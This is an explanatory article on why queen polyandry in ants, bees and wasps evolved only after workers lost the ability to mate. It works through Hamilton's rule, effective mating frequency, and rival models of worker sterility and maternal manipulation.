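# Why multiple mating in social insects came after workers lost the ability to breed as queens

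## Queens, workers and what "irreversible" means

In ants, bees and wasps, queens that mate with many males occur only in lineages whose workers can no longer mate, replace the queen or found a colony. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) established this pattern by comparing 267 species in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*. They also found that mating with a single male was ancestral in all eight social lineages they investigated.

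A colony of these insects is a family, often a very large one. The queen lays the eggs, and her daughters, the workers, build the nest, collect food and raise their younger siblings. In the simplest life cycle, which *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies* treats as the ancestral one, a young queen mates and then starts a new nest on her own. She never mates again, but keeps the sperm alive in an organ called the spermatheca and uses it until she dies. *Transcriptome profiling of the spermatheca* puts this period at two to four years for honeybee queens and possibly ten or more for the queens of most ant species, with several decades for some. A honeybee queen can have over a million offspring in that time.

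The number of males a queen mates with at the start of her adult life therefore determines how genetically mixed her family will be from then on. Not all queens start a colony alone. Honeybee queens leave the nest with a swarm of workers, and some ant colonies take newly mated daughters back in, so that several queens lay eggs side by side. Extra queens also make the family more mixed, but the pattern Hughes and colleagues found concerns extra mates.

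### Sons without fathers

Ants, bees and wasps determine sex by haplodiploidy. An unfertilised egg develops into a male with one set of chromosomes, and a fertilised egg develops into a female with two.

A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm carry the same genes. Two of his daughters by the same queen share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from her. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a given gene by descent, and between these full sisters it is 0.75. Between a sister and her brother it is 0.25, since he received nothing from her father. It is also 0.25 between half-sisters who share only the queen, and 0.5 between a mother and her offspring. Haplodiploidy also means that a female who has never mated can have sons but no daughters, except in a few ants that clone themselves.

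A plain count of mates says little about how mixed a colony is, because one male may father most of it. Biologists correct for this with the effective mating frequency. They square each father's share of the daughters, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

m = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the brackets is the probability that two random daughters have the same father. If a queen has four mates and each fathers a quarter of the daughters, the squares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one male fathers 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number drops to 1.9. Average relatedness among the daughters is 0.25 + 0.5/m, where m is the effective number, which gives 0.375 in the even colony and 0.51 in the lopsided one. Genetically, the lopsided colony is close to one with two equal fathers.

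"High polyandry" means an effective number of mates above two, so the queen with four mates, one of them dominant, does not qualify. Two is a reasonable threshold because a second equal father lowers average relatedness from 0.75 to 0.5, a third lowers it only to 0.42, and no number of fathers can lower it below 0.25. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, split their ant species at two partly for this reason.

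### What workers can still do

A worker is reproductively totipotent if she keeps a female's full potential: she could mate, lay male and female eggs, and take over from the queen or found a colony herself. Turner and colleagues graded ant species by how much of this potential workers have at birth:

1. Full potential. Workers can mate and produce sons and daughters, and no queen caste outdoes them.
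2. Reduced potential. Workers can still mate and have offspring of both sexes, but a more fertile queen caste exists.
3. Sons only. Workers cannot mate, so all their eggs are unfertilised.
4. None. Workers cannot produce offspring, which is the case in 42 per cent of the species.

Ant workers seem to have lost their reproductive potential mostly one step at a time. The exception is a change from full potential to none, which may have happened in a single jump or in steps too quick for the method to detect.

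The loss of workers' ability to mate matters most for the link with multiple mating. A worker who cannot mate cannot lay fertilised eggs, which a colony needs to produce new workers. She can still add sons to her mother's colony, but she cannot keep that colony going after the queen dies or start another.

Biologists often call this condition "worker sterility", which is inaccurate. Boomsma (2009), for instance, wrote of "obligatory sterile eusocial castes" in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*. But *Notch signalling mediates reproductive constraint in the adult worker honeybee* (Duncan, Hyink and Dearden, 2016) reports that adult honeybee workers activate their ovaries and lay male eggs when queen and brood are absent. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, modelled this state, in which workers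 can still produce sons but not daughters, because it is so common.

The fact that workers produce few offspring is poor evidence that they cannot reproduce. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* surveyed 50 species whose workers all have functional ovaries, and in most of them the queen still produced the majority of the males. Workers produced more than half in fewer than one species in ten. In ants, Turner and colleagues found no worker offspring in normally functioning colonies of 95 per cent of species, but workers are incapable of having offspring in less than half that share of species.

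*Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* (Doebeli and Abouheif, 2016) describes the order in which workers lost their reproductive abilities. Early ant societies had winged queens and wingless workers who could mate. Later workers could not mate and laid only male eggs, a change that biologists often call the "point of no return". Workers without any ovaries came last, and in only a few of almost 300 genera. This is compatible with the figure of 42 per cent, which counts species rather than genera, because some of these genera, including the big-headed ants (*Pheidole*), contain a great many species. Turner and colleagues also define their bottom rung by the inability to produce offspring, so workers on it may still have ovaries.

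Workers' ovaries can also supply the colony with food. Doebeli and Abouheif describe carpenter ant workers in whose eggs a protein that marks the future germ cells is often in the wrong place. This fault reduces the workers' ability to produce viable sons, and the colony eats many of the eggs. These workers therefore have working ovaries but little chance of reproducing.

### Two claims under one word

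"Irreversible" can mean that a lineage, once past a certain stage, never returns to solitary life. It can also mean that workers, once they have lost an ability such as mating, never regain it over later generations. The two claims are easy to confuse because the same event, the loss of worker mating, figures in both. (Biologists also say that an individual larva's caste is irreversible once development has set it, but that is a fact about growth and implies nothing about what descendants may do.)

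Colony life is optional for some bees. *A unified model of Hymenopteran preadaptations* cites two sweat bees, *Halictus sexcinctus* and *Halictus rubicundus*, that nest alone in some regions and with helpers in others, depending on the length of the season. Helpers in the simpler sweat bee societies also keep the potential to reproduce.

Turner and colleagues estimate that ant workers lost the ability to mate about 16 times and regained it about 5 times. If that is right, the loss is reversible. But these lineages kept living in colonies, so this does not contradict the claim that they cannot return to solitary life.

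The term "major evolutionary transition" comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who used it for the steps at which separate units became parts of a larger one, as cells did in the first animal bodies. Their account required that the parts stop breeding independently and that the whole acquire adaptations of its own. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) add that the change must be irreversible, with no return to free, independent life.

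Boomsma and Gawne argue that the change is irreversible because of how castes develop. In *Polistes* paper wasps, breeder and helper are roles, and if the dominant egg-layer disappears, another female moves up the hierarchy to replace her. A queen and a worker that differ in bodily form need separate developmental pathways, which natural selection must build over a great many generations. Once every member of the colony develops into either a breeder or an unmated helper for life, each caste depends on the other, and selection can specialise them further without keeping either able to live alone. Boomsma and Gawne compare this division to the one between germ cells and the rest of an animal's body.

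The argument explains why a return to solitary life should be difficult, but it does not show that one is impossible. A bumblebee queen founds her nest alone and does all the work until her first daughters emerge, so her species still has females that can manage by themselves for a while. The evidence against a return in such cases is the record of four origins: the ants, one group of bees (honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees), the vespine wasps (yellowjackets and hornets) and the higher termites. Boomsma and Gawne know of no return to free solitary life in these groups. They count parasites that have given up their own workers and live off another species' colony as reductions rather than returns. Four origins is a small number, though each has had a long time and many species in which a reversal could have occurred.

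Boomsma and Gawne also hold that no lineage that crossed the line has regained helpers who can mate. The ant estimates are evidence against this claim, but they aren't decisive because biologists have resolved the ant family tree only to the level of genera.

### Eusociality and the superorganism

Part of the confusion comes from the word "eusocial". Suzanne Batra coined it in 1966 for sweat bees in which a mother survives to work alongside a few grown daughters who look much like her. In 1971 Edward O. Wilson widened it to any society with cooperative care of the young, overlapping generations and a division of labour in reproduction, which put honeybees and sweat bees in the same category. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* recounts how a report of eusociality in naked mole-rats later encouraged biologists to look for one scheme that would cover mammals as well. Batra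 disliked the broader usage, and in 1977 she proposed "hypersocial" for honeybees and stingless bees, whose queens cannot begin a nest without a swarm of workers.

Boomsma and Gawne object that Wilson's category includes societies on both sides of the point of no return. A hypothesis about "the origin of eusociality" may concern a daughter who helps this summer and could breed the next, or a worker physically unable to mate, and the same explanation need not fit both. They prefer the older term "superorganism" as the entomologist William Morton Wheeler used it in 1911, for colonies whose queens and workers are physically distinct. They equate it with obligate eusociality, in which neither caste is totipotent.

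The honeybee researcher Thomas Seeley had reserved "superorganism" for advanced societies with little or no internal conflict. Boomsma and Gawne reject that test because conflict persists even in the societies he had in mind, such as honeybee colonies, where workers kill their brothers. Seeley's definition would also exclude bumblebees and vespine wasps, which they regard as closest to the ancestors that first made the transition.

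*Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility* (2021) uses a stricter rule, which includes only species whose workers cannot reproduce at all. It argues that a colony becomes a single unit of selection only when workers can pass on their genes solely through the colony's success. Honeybees don't qualify because their workers can lay eggs that develop into males, which gives the workers some fitness of their own. The three rules classify familiar animals quite differently.

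| | Eusocial (Wilson) | Superorganism (Boomsma and Gawne) | Superorganism (sterile workers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked mole-rats | yes | no | no |
| *Polistes* paper wasps | yes | no | no |
| Bumblebees | yes | yes | no |
| Honeybees | yes | yes | no |
| Big-headed ants (*Pheidole*) | yes | yes | yes |

The 2021 article argues that loss of totipotency is a poor criterion, since workers in many lower termites can never become winged breeders yet still reproduce inside the nest where they were born. This is a reason not to use the phrase "loss of totipotency" without qualification. The objection is weaker against Boomsma and Gawne, who require workers to remain unmated for life and so exclude the lower termites. Sterility also has a weakness as a boundary for anyone who wants the boundary to be one-way. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete worker sterility arose about 17 times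 in ants and disappeared about 20 times, whereas the loss of mating has been reversed much less often. Defenders of the sterility criterion could fairly answer that they never based it on irreversibility.

Bumblebees are a difficult case for Boomsma and Gawne, who treat physical castes and lifelong unmated workers as a single boundary. A bumblebee worker can be physically distinct from a queen and still be able to mate. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* reports that bumblebee workers still have complete spermathecae 25 to 40 million years after their lineage acquired distinct castes, and that under certain social conditions they can mate and produce colonies. It suggests that selection may have preserved this ability because queens of these annual species sometimes die early.

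## Why theory expects single mating first and multiple mating later

A daughter who stays in her mother's nest as a worker raises siblings instead of her own offspring. The more males her mother has mated with, the less closely she is related to those siblings, and the more of them she must raise to make up for the offspring she gives up. As long as workers can leave and breed, a queen with many mates therefore risks losing her helpers. That risk disappears once workers can neither mate nor found a nest, so biologists expect single mating to come first and multiple mating later.

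### Siblings against offspring

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how natural selection can favour a trait that lowers an animal's own reproduction. Copies of a gene reach the next generation through relatives as well as through offspring. Biologists therefore count an animal's own young together with the extra relatives who exist because of its help, weight each by relatedness, and call the total inclusive fitness. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes Hamilton's rule for a daughter who might help her mother as

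b × r_sib > c × r_off

Here b is the number of additional siblings a worker rears by helping, c is the number of offspring she loses by helping, and the two r terms are her relatedness to siblings and to offspring. A gene that makes daughters stay and help becomes more common if the additional siblings carry more copies of it than the lost offspring would have.

The number of mates enters when the rule is rearranged:

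b / c > r_off / r_sib

The right-hand side is the number of extra siblings a worker must raise for each offspring she gives up. Selection favors helping only when she raises more than that number.

A worker's relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5, for sons as well as daughters and however many males she mates with. Her relatedness to her siblings depends on her mother. Suppose the queen has mated with k males and each fathers an equal share of her daughters. The effective mating frequency is then k, and average relatedness among the daughters is 1/4 + 1/(2k). A worker's relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4 whatever the value of k. If the colony invests equally in the two sexes, her average relatedness to siblings lies halfway between the two figures:

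r_sib = 1/4 + 1/(4k)

Dividing 0.5 by this average gives 2k/(k + 1), the ratio of benefit to cost that helping has to exceed.

| Mates of the queen (k) | Relatedness to sisters | Relatedness to brothers | Average to siblings | Benefit-to-cost ratio that helping must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

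The second mate raises the ratio by a third of its full range, and the next eight together add about half of the range. The ratio also has a ceiling, so even with a hundred fathers in the colony, a worker who raises twice as many siblings as she could have had offspring still does better by helping. Multiple mating therefore makes helping harder to sustain but not impossible. In some models, helping can evolve when queens mate two or three times if helpers are productive enough, as in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*.

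These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The colony invests equally in sons and daughters.** A worker in a colony that raised only sisters would need just 0.67 of a sister per lost offspring under a singly mated queen, and exactly 1 under a queen with two mates. But this advantage lasts only while other colonies raise more males. If they all raised mostly females, males would be scarce, each would father more offspring on average, and brothers would be worth more to raise.
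- **The males father equal shares.** Where they do not, the effective mating frequency replaces k. The ratio is 1.6 for a queen with four equal mates, but only 1.32 if one of the four fathers 70 per cent of the daughters.
- **One queen lays all the eggs, and her mates are unrelated to her and to each other.** Inbreeding would raise relatedness within the colony, and a second queen would usually lower it.
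- **Workers help full and half-sisters alike.** This one has good support. Bourke notes that workers under a multiply mated queen have a potential conflict over which larvae to raise as new queens, and that it does not break out because they cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters.

The rule also assumes that a sibling and an offspring are equally likely to survive and breed. If the young of a large, well-defended nest do better than those of a lone mother, each sibling is worth more than the table shows, and helping is easier to sustain.

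### One partner for life

With a singly mated queen, r_sib and r_off are both 0.5 and cancel out of the rule, which leaves b > c. Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, based the monogamy hypothesis he proposed in 2007 on this fact. In 2009 he argued that, under single mating, any advantage of helping, however small, is enough to establish permanent castes, as long as it lasts throughout the lives of whole cohorts of helpers. The large benefits of colony life could come later.

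This matters because the first colonies were small and their first helpers cannot have been very productive. Suppose a daughter who stayed could raise 5 per cent more siblings than she could have raised offspring alone. Selection would favour her staying if her mother had mated once. If her mother had mated twice, the advantage would have to exceed 33 per cent.

The advantage of helping also has to last. If helping is better in some years and breeding alone is better in others, selection favours daughters who can do either, depending on circumstances. A worker caste fixed during development lacks that flexibility, so it can evolve only if helping is the better option generation after generation, for all the daughters who become workers.

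The mother's single partner has to be her partner for life, for the same reason. A worker who has irreversibly developed as a worker depends on siblings who do not exist yet. If her mother took a new mate, the later young would be half-siblings of both sexes with a relatedness of 0.25, and the ratio would rise from 1 to 2. If a full sister replaced the mother, the worker would be raising nieces and nephews with a relatedness of 0.375, and the ratio would be 1.33. A series of faithful partnerships is therefore not enough. Ant, bee and wasp queens do all their mating at the start of adult life, so they never take new mates later. Boomsma and Gawne point out that this holds even in the species whose queens now mate with many males. In those species, the set of fathers stays the same throughout the colony's life.

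Boomsma compares the founding pair to a fertilised egg. An animal's body begins when one sperm and one egg fuse, and no further sperm contributes genes to it. Every cell in the body descends from that single cell, so a body cell is related by 1 to its sister cells and would be related by 1 to any offspring cells it produced alone. The two relatedness terms in Hamilton's rule are therefore equal and cancel, as they do in the colony, where both are 0.5. Boomsma also compares the later growth of insect colonies, from small families to very large ones, to the growth of multicellular bodies.

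Boomsma and Gawne regard strict monogamy as necessary but not sufficient for this transition, just as they regard the single-cell stage for complex bodies. Workers must also gain more by helping than by breeding on their own. For example, sweat bee queens nearly always mate once, yet no sweat bee lineage has evolved a caste of workers who cannot mate.

Bourke accepts that the two relatedness terms must be equal for the transition to happen, but thinks this may not be the only condition, because a family is not a clone. His main example is conflict over who replaces the founding queen. If the queen mated once, a daughter who mates and takes over the nest is related to her own offspring by 0.5, the same as to the siblings they replace, so she gains if she would be even slightly more productive than her mother. Her sisters would raise nieces and nephews, related to them by 0.375, instead of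 siblings at 0.5, so they gain only if she is more than 1.33 times as productive. The mother would have grandchildren, at 0.25, instead of offspring at 0.5, and gains only if her daughter is more than twice as productive. A daughter who could do 10 per cent better than an ageing queen is therefore in conflict with both the queen and the other workers. The cells of a body can't have this conflict because all these values are 1 for them.

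This objection is fair, because single mating makes a daughter indifferent between raising a sibling and raising an offspring but does not stop her from competing to be queen while she can still mate. Boomsma's framework deals with this by requiring that the group be closed to genes from outside, so a daughter cannot mate with an outside male and take over. Bourke objects that the framework does not fully explain how that closure evolved.

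The hypothesis is also narrower than its critics sometimes assume. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, insists that it covers only the origin of castes that are fixed before adulthood, and was never a theory of helpers who can still breed. He admits that tests and later versions of the hypothesis invited the misreading by using the word "eusociality". On this account, a lineage with fixed castes whose founders had mated with several males would count against the hypothesis, but a few helpers in a sweat bee nest with a twice-mated mother would not. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* disputes the relatedness argument, while Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, defend it for the evolution of sterile workers.

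### What changes when workers cannot leave

Boomsma's hypothesis explains why single mating came first. Multiple mating could come later because Hamilton's rule also depends on how many offspring a worker loses by helping, and a worker who can no longer mate loses very few by staying.

Invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a worker who stays adds six siblings to the colony over her lifetime, and that a worker who leaves, mates and founds a nest raises five offspring on average. Leaving is then worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, in units of relatedness. If the workers of a later species cannot mate, a worker could still stop helping and lay unfertilised eggs, from which she might raise one son, worth 0.5. If she cannot lay eggs at all, her alternative to helping is worth nothing.

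| Mates of the queen | Staying (six siblings) | Leaving to found a nest (five offspring) | Cannot mate (one son) | Cannot lay eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

While workers can still breed as queens, staying is better than leaving only if the queen has mated once. If she has mated with two or more males, leaving is better, and a gene that made daughters leave would spread among her offspring. Once workers have lost the ability to breed as queens, staying is better in every row. Even with ten fathers, it is worth more than three times as much as the son, and it would remain better with any number of fathers because six siblings are never worth less than 1.5.

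A queen's relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5 whether she mates once or ten times. Mating with more males may take more time and put her in more danger during mating flights, and as long as her daughters can leave, she may also lose her workforce. Once workers can no longer mate, this last risk, which is probably the largest, disappears. After that, a modest benefit from extra mates can be enough to favour multiple mating.

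So the argument explains why workers came to tolerate multiple mating, but not why a queen would mate more than once. In the example, the workers are worse off for it, since the same labour is worth 3.0 to them if the queen has one mate and 1.65 if she has ten. They tolerate it because they have no better option. Even then, selection would not favour extra mates unless they gave the queen some advantage.

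Nor does the constraint vanish completely while workers can lay eggs. In the example, a worker under a singly mated queen would need to raise more than six sons before laying paid better than helping. With ten fathers she would need only 3.3. Workers who can produce many sons cheaply could therefore still respond to a fall in relatedness. They also have a motive to replace the queen's sons with their own that does not depend on the number of fathers at all, because a son is related to them by 0.5 and a brother by 0.25. (Whether the other workers let those sons live does depend on it.)

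Hughes and colleagues therefore say that multiple mating will "normally" evolve only after workers have lost totipotency. An exception could arise if helpers in some species raised three siblings for every offspring they gave up. Leaving would then never be worthwhile, however many males the queen mated with, so queens could evolve multiple mating while their workers were still totipotent.

A worker's alternative to helping can also disappear gradually. *Colony Size Evolution and the Origin of Eusociality in Corbiculate Bees* describes how a worker's prospects of taking over from the queen decline as the colony grows, because more workers compete for one position. If all workers had an equal chance, each would have a one in ten chance in a nest of ten workers and a one in a thousand chance in a nest of a thousand. Workers in a large colony could therefore have almost as little chance of inheriting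 the nest as workers that cannot mate. But colony growth alone does not prevent a worker from leaving to found a nest elsewhere, whereas losing the ability to mate rules out both options.

This makes the idea harder to test. If large colonies both lower the value of a worker's alternative and make extra mates more useful to the queen, then a link between colony size and multiple mating would fit either explanation.

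### Selection between whole colonies

The worked example compares one worker's options, whereas Twyman and Gardner (online 2025, print 2026) asked in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* how selection acts on the whole colony once workers have no offspring. They wanted to know when biologists can justifiably treat a colony as a single individual that acts as if to maximise its own reproduction. An earlier proof of this kind, by Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen in 2009, covered groups of interchangeable members with no selection inside the group, so it did not apply to a colony divided into queens and workers.

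Their model has a large population of colonies, each with one queen and a fixed number of workers. Every individual has a genetic score, a weighted sum of its genes for whatever trait is of interest. Since only queens reproduce, a colony contributes only its queen's genes to later generations, and its score is simply hers. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, then gives the change in the average score due to natural selection as

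Δp = Cov(w, p)

where w is the expected reproductive success of a colony, p is its genetic score, and the covariance runs across colonies. If colonies with high scores produce more new queens and males than others, the score rises. Normally such an equation would need another term for selection among the members of a colony, for cases in which some of them outbreed the rest. Here that term is zero, because workers do not breed. Selection acts wholly between colonies.

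Twyman and Gardner then show that this equation matches the mathematics of an agent trying to do as well as possible, with the colony as the agent. They establish six correspondences between the two. When all colonies are doing the best they can, for example, gene frequencies stay put and no rare variant can spread. When all are doing equally badly, frequencies also stay put for the moment, but a better variant could spread if one arrived. When colonies differ, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with colony success. (For the rare variant they assume a complete colony with the new genetic make-up, as if it had migrated in. A real mutation starts in one individual, so this makes the proof easier than the evolutionary process.)

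Relatedness matters in this model only when the workers' genes affect how the colony turns out. A worker cannot pass on her genes herself, so a gene that makes her a better forager spreads only if the queen carries it too. The strength of selection on such a gene is therefore the product of three quantities:

- the effect of the workers' genes on colony success,
- the relatedness between workers and queen,
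- the genetic variation among queens.

If relatedness is zero, the product is zero and nothing evolves. If relatedness is positive but low, selection is slower but acts in the same direction. As in the last column of the example, the alternative is worth nothing, so any positive relatedness is enough.

The model uses one relatedness value, but a real colony has several. A worker's relatedness to her mother is 0.5 however many males her mother mated with. Extra mates lower the worker's relatedness to the colony's new queens, but never below 0.25. The condition holds for both values, so multiple mating cannot break the link between what workers do and what selection favours.

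Twyman and Gardner use this result to explain why lineages with fixed castes have often gone on to evolve multiple mating. Once only queens breed, relatedness no longer needs to be high, and selection favours whatever number of mates raises the colony's output. They suggest that extra mates might, for instance, let a queen store more sperm and produce a larger workforce. They do not claim to explain how such castes began, and rely instead on the finding that castes arose only where queens mated once.

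The proof requires one queen to have all the offspring. If workers lay some of the male eggs, or if a colony has several queens, selection also acts within the colony and all six correspondences fail. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that a complete monopoly is rare and that biologists have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants. Ants may fairly often meet the worker part of this requirement, since the workers of many species cannot produce offspring, but many ant colonies have more than one queen. The model also leaves out haplodiploidy, and with it the conflict between queens and workers over how many males to raise.

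If workers lay even one male egg in a thousand, the proof no longer applies exactly to their colony, but selection within the colony is still weak compared with selection between colonies. Honeybees are an example, since their queens mate with many males and their workers can still lay male eggs. The fewer of the workers' sons survive, the better the result describes honeybees.

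## Models that question whether single mating was needed

The argument from relatedness compares a worker's average relatedness to her siblings with her relatedness to her own offspring. Several theorists have instead followed particular genes through particular families. In some of their models, helping or worker sterility evolves more easily when queens mate with several males. Some of the theorists start with solitary mothers and work out when a daughter will stay, while others start with workers who can no longer mate and work out when they will stop laying male eggs.

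### Workers who stop laying sons

Jason Olejarz, Benjamin Allen, Carl Veller and Martin Nowak modelled the later step, in which workers stop laying eggs, in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015). Their workers cannot mate but do lay male eggs, and each worker's son replaces one of the queen's sons. A rare mutation in the workers' own genes then makes them stop laying. In the main version, a worker must inherit it from both parents to stop. The number of males a queen mates with cannot evolve.

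A worker who stops laying swaps sons for brothers, who are only half as closely related to her. The mutation can therefore spread only if it makes her colony more productive. Let r(z) be the output of new queens and males in a colony where a fraction z of the workers are sterile, and p(z) the share of that colony's males who are the queen's sons. Under single mating, a rare mutation spreads if

r(½) / r(0) > (6 + 2p(0)) / (5 + 3p(0))

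and under double mating it spreads if

r(¼) / r(0) > (6 + 3p(0)) / (5 + 3p(0) + p(¼))

The fractions ½ and ¼ come from the families in which sterile workers first appear. If a queen carries one copy of the mutation and her only mate carries it too, half of her workers are sterile. If she also has a second mate that doesn't carry it, a quarter of her workers are sterile.

When workers initially lay all the males (p(0) = 0), a colony with half its workers sterile has to produce 20 per cent more than a colony with no sterile workers. When the queen already lays nearly all the males, a very small gain is enough, but some definite gain is always necessary. This condition is stricter than Boomsma's because a worker's son in this model displaces a brother rather than an average sibling.

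In one of their examples, the queen's sons make up 80 per cent of the males when no worker is sterile and 90 per cent when a quarter are. The required gain is then 2.7 per cent under single mating, where half the workers are sterile, and 1.2 per cent under double mating, where a quarter are. The lower figure is not necessarily easier to reach, because it applies to a colony with fewer sterile workers. Suppose output rises in proportion to the number of sterile workers, up to 5 per cent when all of them are sterile. The half-sterile colony gains 2.5 per cent, which is too little, and the quarter-sterile colony gains 1.25 per cent, which is just enough, so sterility spreads only if queens mate twice. Olejarz and colleagues concluded that single mating plays no crucial role in the evolution of workers who do not reproduce, and they called inclusive fitness theory "an unnecessary construct".

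Davies and Gardner reproduced these results and then dropped the assumption that the mutation sterilises every worker it affects. Under that assumption, half the workers are sterile in the decisive singly mated families and a quarter in the decisive doubly mated ones. If half is too many and a quarter is about right, doubly mated families have an advantage that has nothing to do with relatedness. If the mutation instead sterilises each affected worker with probability v, the fractions become v/2 and v/4. Singly mated families can then have any sterile fraction up to a half, including a quarter, and their members are also more closely related.

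Davies and Gardner also distinguished altruistic sterility, which leaves the queen and the other laying workers with more offspring, from spiteful sterility, which leaves some of them with fewer. Olejarz and colleagues' example appears to be spiteful. When a quarter of the workers stop laying, workers' sons fall from 20 to 10 per cent of the males, so the workers who still lay have about a third fewer sons each. This could happen if, for instance, the queen destroys a larger share of workers' eggs when fewer workers lay.

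To see how general their result was, Davies and Gardner constructed 100,000 random cases by each of five methods. Altruistic sterility could begin to spread under single mating but not double mating in 4 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and the reverse never happened. In the remaining cases, the number of mates made no difference to whether it could begin to spread. Spiteful sterility could begin to spread under double mating but not single mating in up to 2 per cent of cases.

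The result depends on some variety in the available mutations. If all of them were dominant, so that one copy made a worker sterile, double mating could occasionally be more favourable. But little variety is needed, since mutations that sterilise either half or all of the affected workers give equivalent results. This matters because a mutation with a very weak effect may disappear by chance in a small population before selection can favour it.

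Both models assume that sterility is voluntary, meaning that the worker's own genes cause it. Davies and Gardner point out that the number of mates should have no effect if mothers impose sterility, and that single mating inhibits worker policing, in which workers destroy one another's eggs. They also find Olejarz and colleagues' contrast with Boomsma's hypothesis potentially misleading, because the workers in both models already belong to an unmated caste.

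### Helpers who may inherit the nest

Researchers also disagree about whether the earlier step, a daughter staying with her mother, required single mating. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated populations without helpers in which females mated either once or several times, then introduced a gene for helping. Under a wide range of conditions, the gene spread faster when females mated several times. When he also let the number of mates evolve, multiple mating was advantageous.

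Multiple mating helps because it spreads a rare gene for helping over more families. If one male in ten carries the gene, a female with one mate has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, and a female with five mates has a 41 per cent chance. If only one of the five carries it, her family will contain fewer helpers than if he had been her only mate, but the first helper may matter much more than additional ones.

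In the same year Lutz Fromhage and Hanna Kokko published a nearly identical model in which single mating favoured helping. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, traced the contradiction between the two models to a single assumption about what happens when the mother dies. In his model a surviving helper takes over as breeder, whereas in theirs the family dies with her. Swapping this assumption makes each model give the other's results.

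The assumption has this effect because a helper who may inherit the nest is working partly for herself, and her mother's extra mates do not reduce that part of her benefit. A worker who cannot mate has no chance of inheriting, so the 2011 result applies to helpers who can still breed, as in *Polistes* wasps, where the chance of inheriting the nest predicts cooperation among females waiting in a queue.

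Nonacs accepts Hamilton's rule and agrees that helping a full sibling gives a higher return than helping a half-sibling. But he argues that the rule alone cannot predict the effect of single mating, which depends on who controls the helper's role and whether she can inherit. He writes that opponents of inclusive fitness use special cases to denounce the theory in general, while its defenders dismiss each exception as a special case even as the exceptions accumulate.

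He also asks why the rule seems to work in only one direction. If high relatedness made sterility worthwhile, a later change to multiple mating should have produced more conflict, and sterile workers, who have the same genes as queens, should sometimes have become fertile again. Workers who cannot mate have little to gain by refusing to help, which may explain the lack of conflict. It does not explain why mutations should never restore a lost ability, though Turner and colleagues estimate that they sometimes have in ants.

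### Mothers who underfeed their daughters

A mother is twice as closely related to her own offspring as to her daughter's, so she gains from a daughter's help if it gives her more than half an extra offspring for each grandchild she loses. The daughter's threshold is at least twice as high. Help that falls between the two thresholds raises the mother's inclusive fitness and lowers the daughter's. In maternal manipulation, a mother changes her daughter's condition or behaviour so that the daughter helps.

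Some field evidence supports maternal manipulation. Nonacs cites studies of several species whose daughters can all breed. Helpers in these studies gained significantly less inclusive fitness than they could have expected from leaving, so helping does not look like a free choice. In the tropical sweat bee *Megalopta genalis*, other studies point strongly to how the mother feeds her daughters as a cause of helping, and the proportion of nests with helpers closely matches what models of maternal manipulation predict.

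Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024), in *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality*, simulated mothers' and daughters' traits evolving together in 1,000 nests over a million years, with two broods a year. A mother's genes determine how much food she gives each spring daughter, and so how large the daughter becomes. A daughter's genes determine how likely she is, at a given size, to stay and help with the summer brood rather than leave and breed. Each simulation begins with solitary mothers and large daughters, nearly all of whom leave. The average number of mates is set in advance, between 1 and 2.

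In the first version, a female of a given size gathers the same amount of food whether she breeds or helps. Helping then evolved when females averaged fewer than about 1.3 mates, whether or not mothers could control their daughters' size. This happens because most males from the spring brood survive to mate with females from the summer brood, so males born in summer face more competition and are worth less to raise. A spring daughter who helps with the summer brood therefore gains mainly from her sisters, to whom she is unusually closely related.

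In the second version, small females do worse as breeders than as helpers, perhaps because they lack the reserves to develop their ovaries. When small females had this handicap and mothers controlled their daughters' size, helping became established at an average of 1.4 mates. At averages of 1.5 or more, populations were mixed, with some daughters from the same nest helping and others leaving. When the handicap was stronger, these populations were fully social instead.

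Helpers averaged 4.15 units in size when mothers mated once and 2.83 when mothers mated twice. Under the model's food-gathering functions, a female of size 4.15 gathers about 6 per cent more as a helper than as a breeder, and a female of size 2.83 gathers about 56 per cent more. A doubly mated mother thus manipulates her daughters by making them so small that helping becomes their better option, even though the siblings they raise are less closely related to them.

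The abstract's phrase "highly promiscuous mating" overstates what was simulated. No female had more than two mates, and biologists usually define high polyandry as more than that. In the runs with exactly two mates, helping persisted in 6 of 20 and the other 14 remained solitary. Rees-Baylis and colleagues also classed a nest as eusocial if it had at least one helper in summer, a much weaker criterion than having fixed castes.

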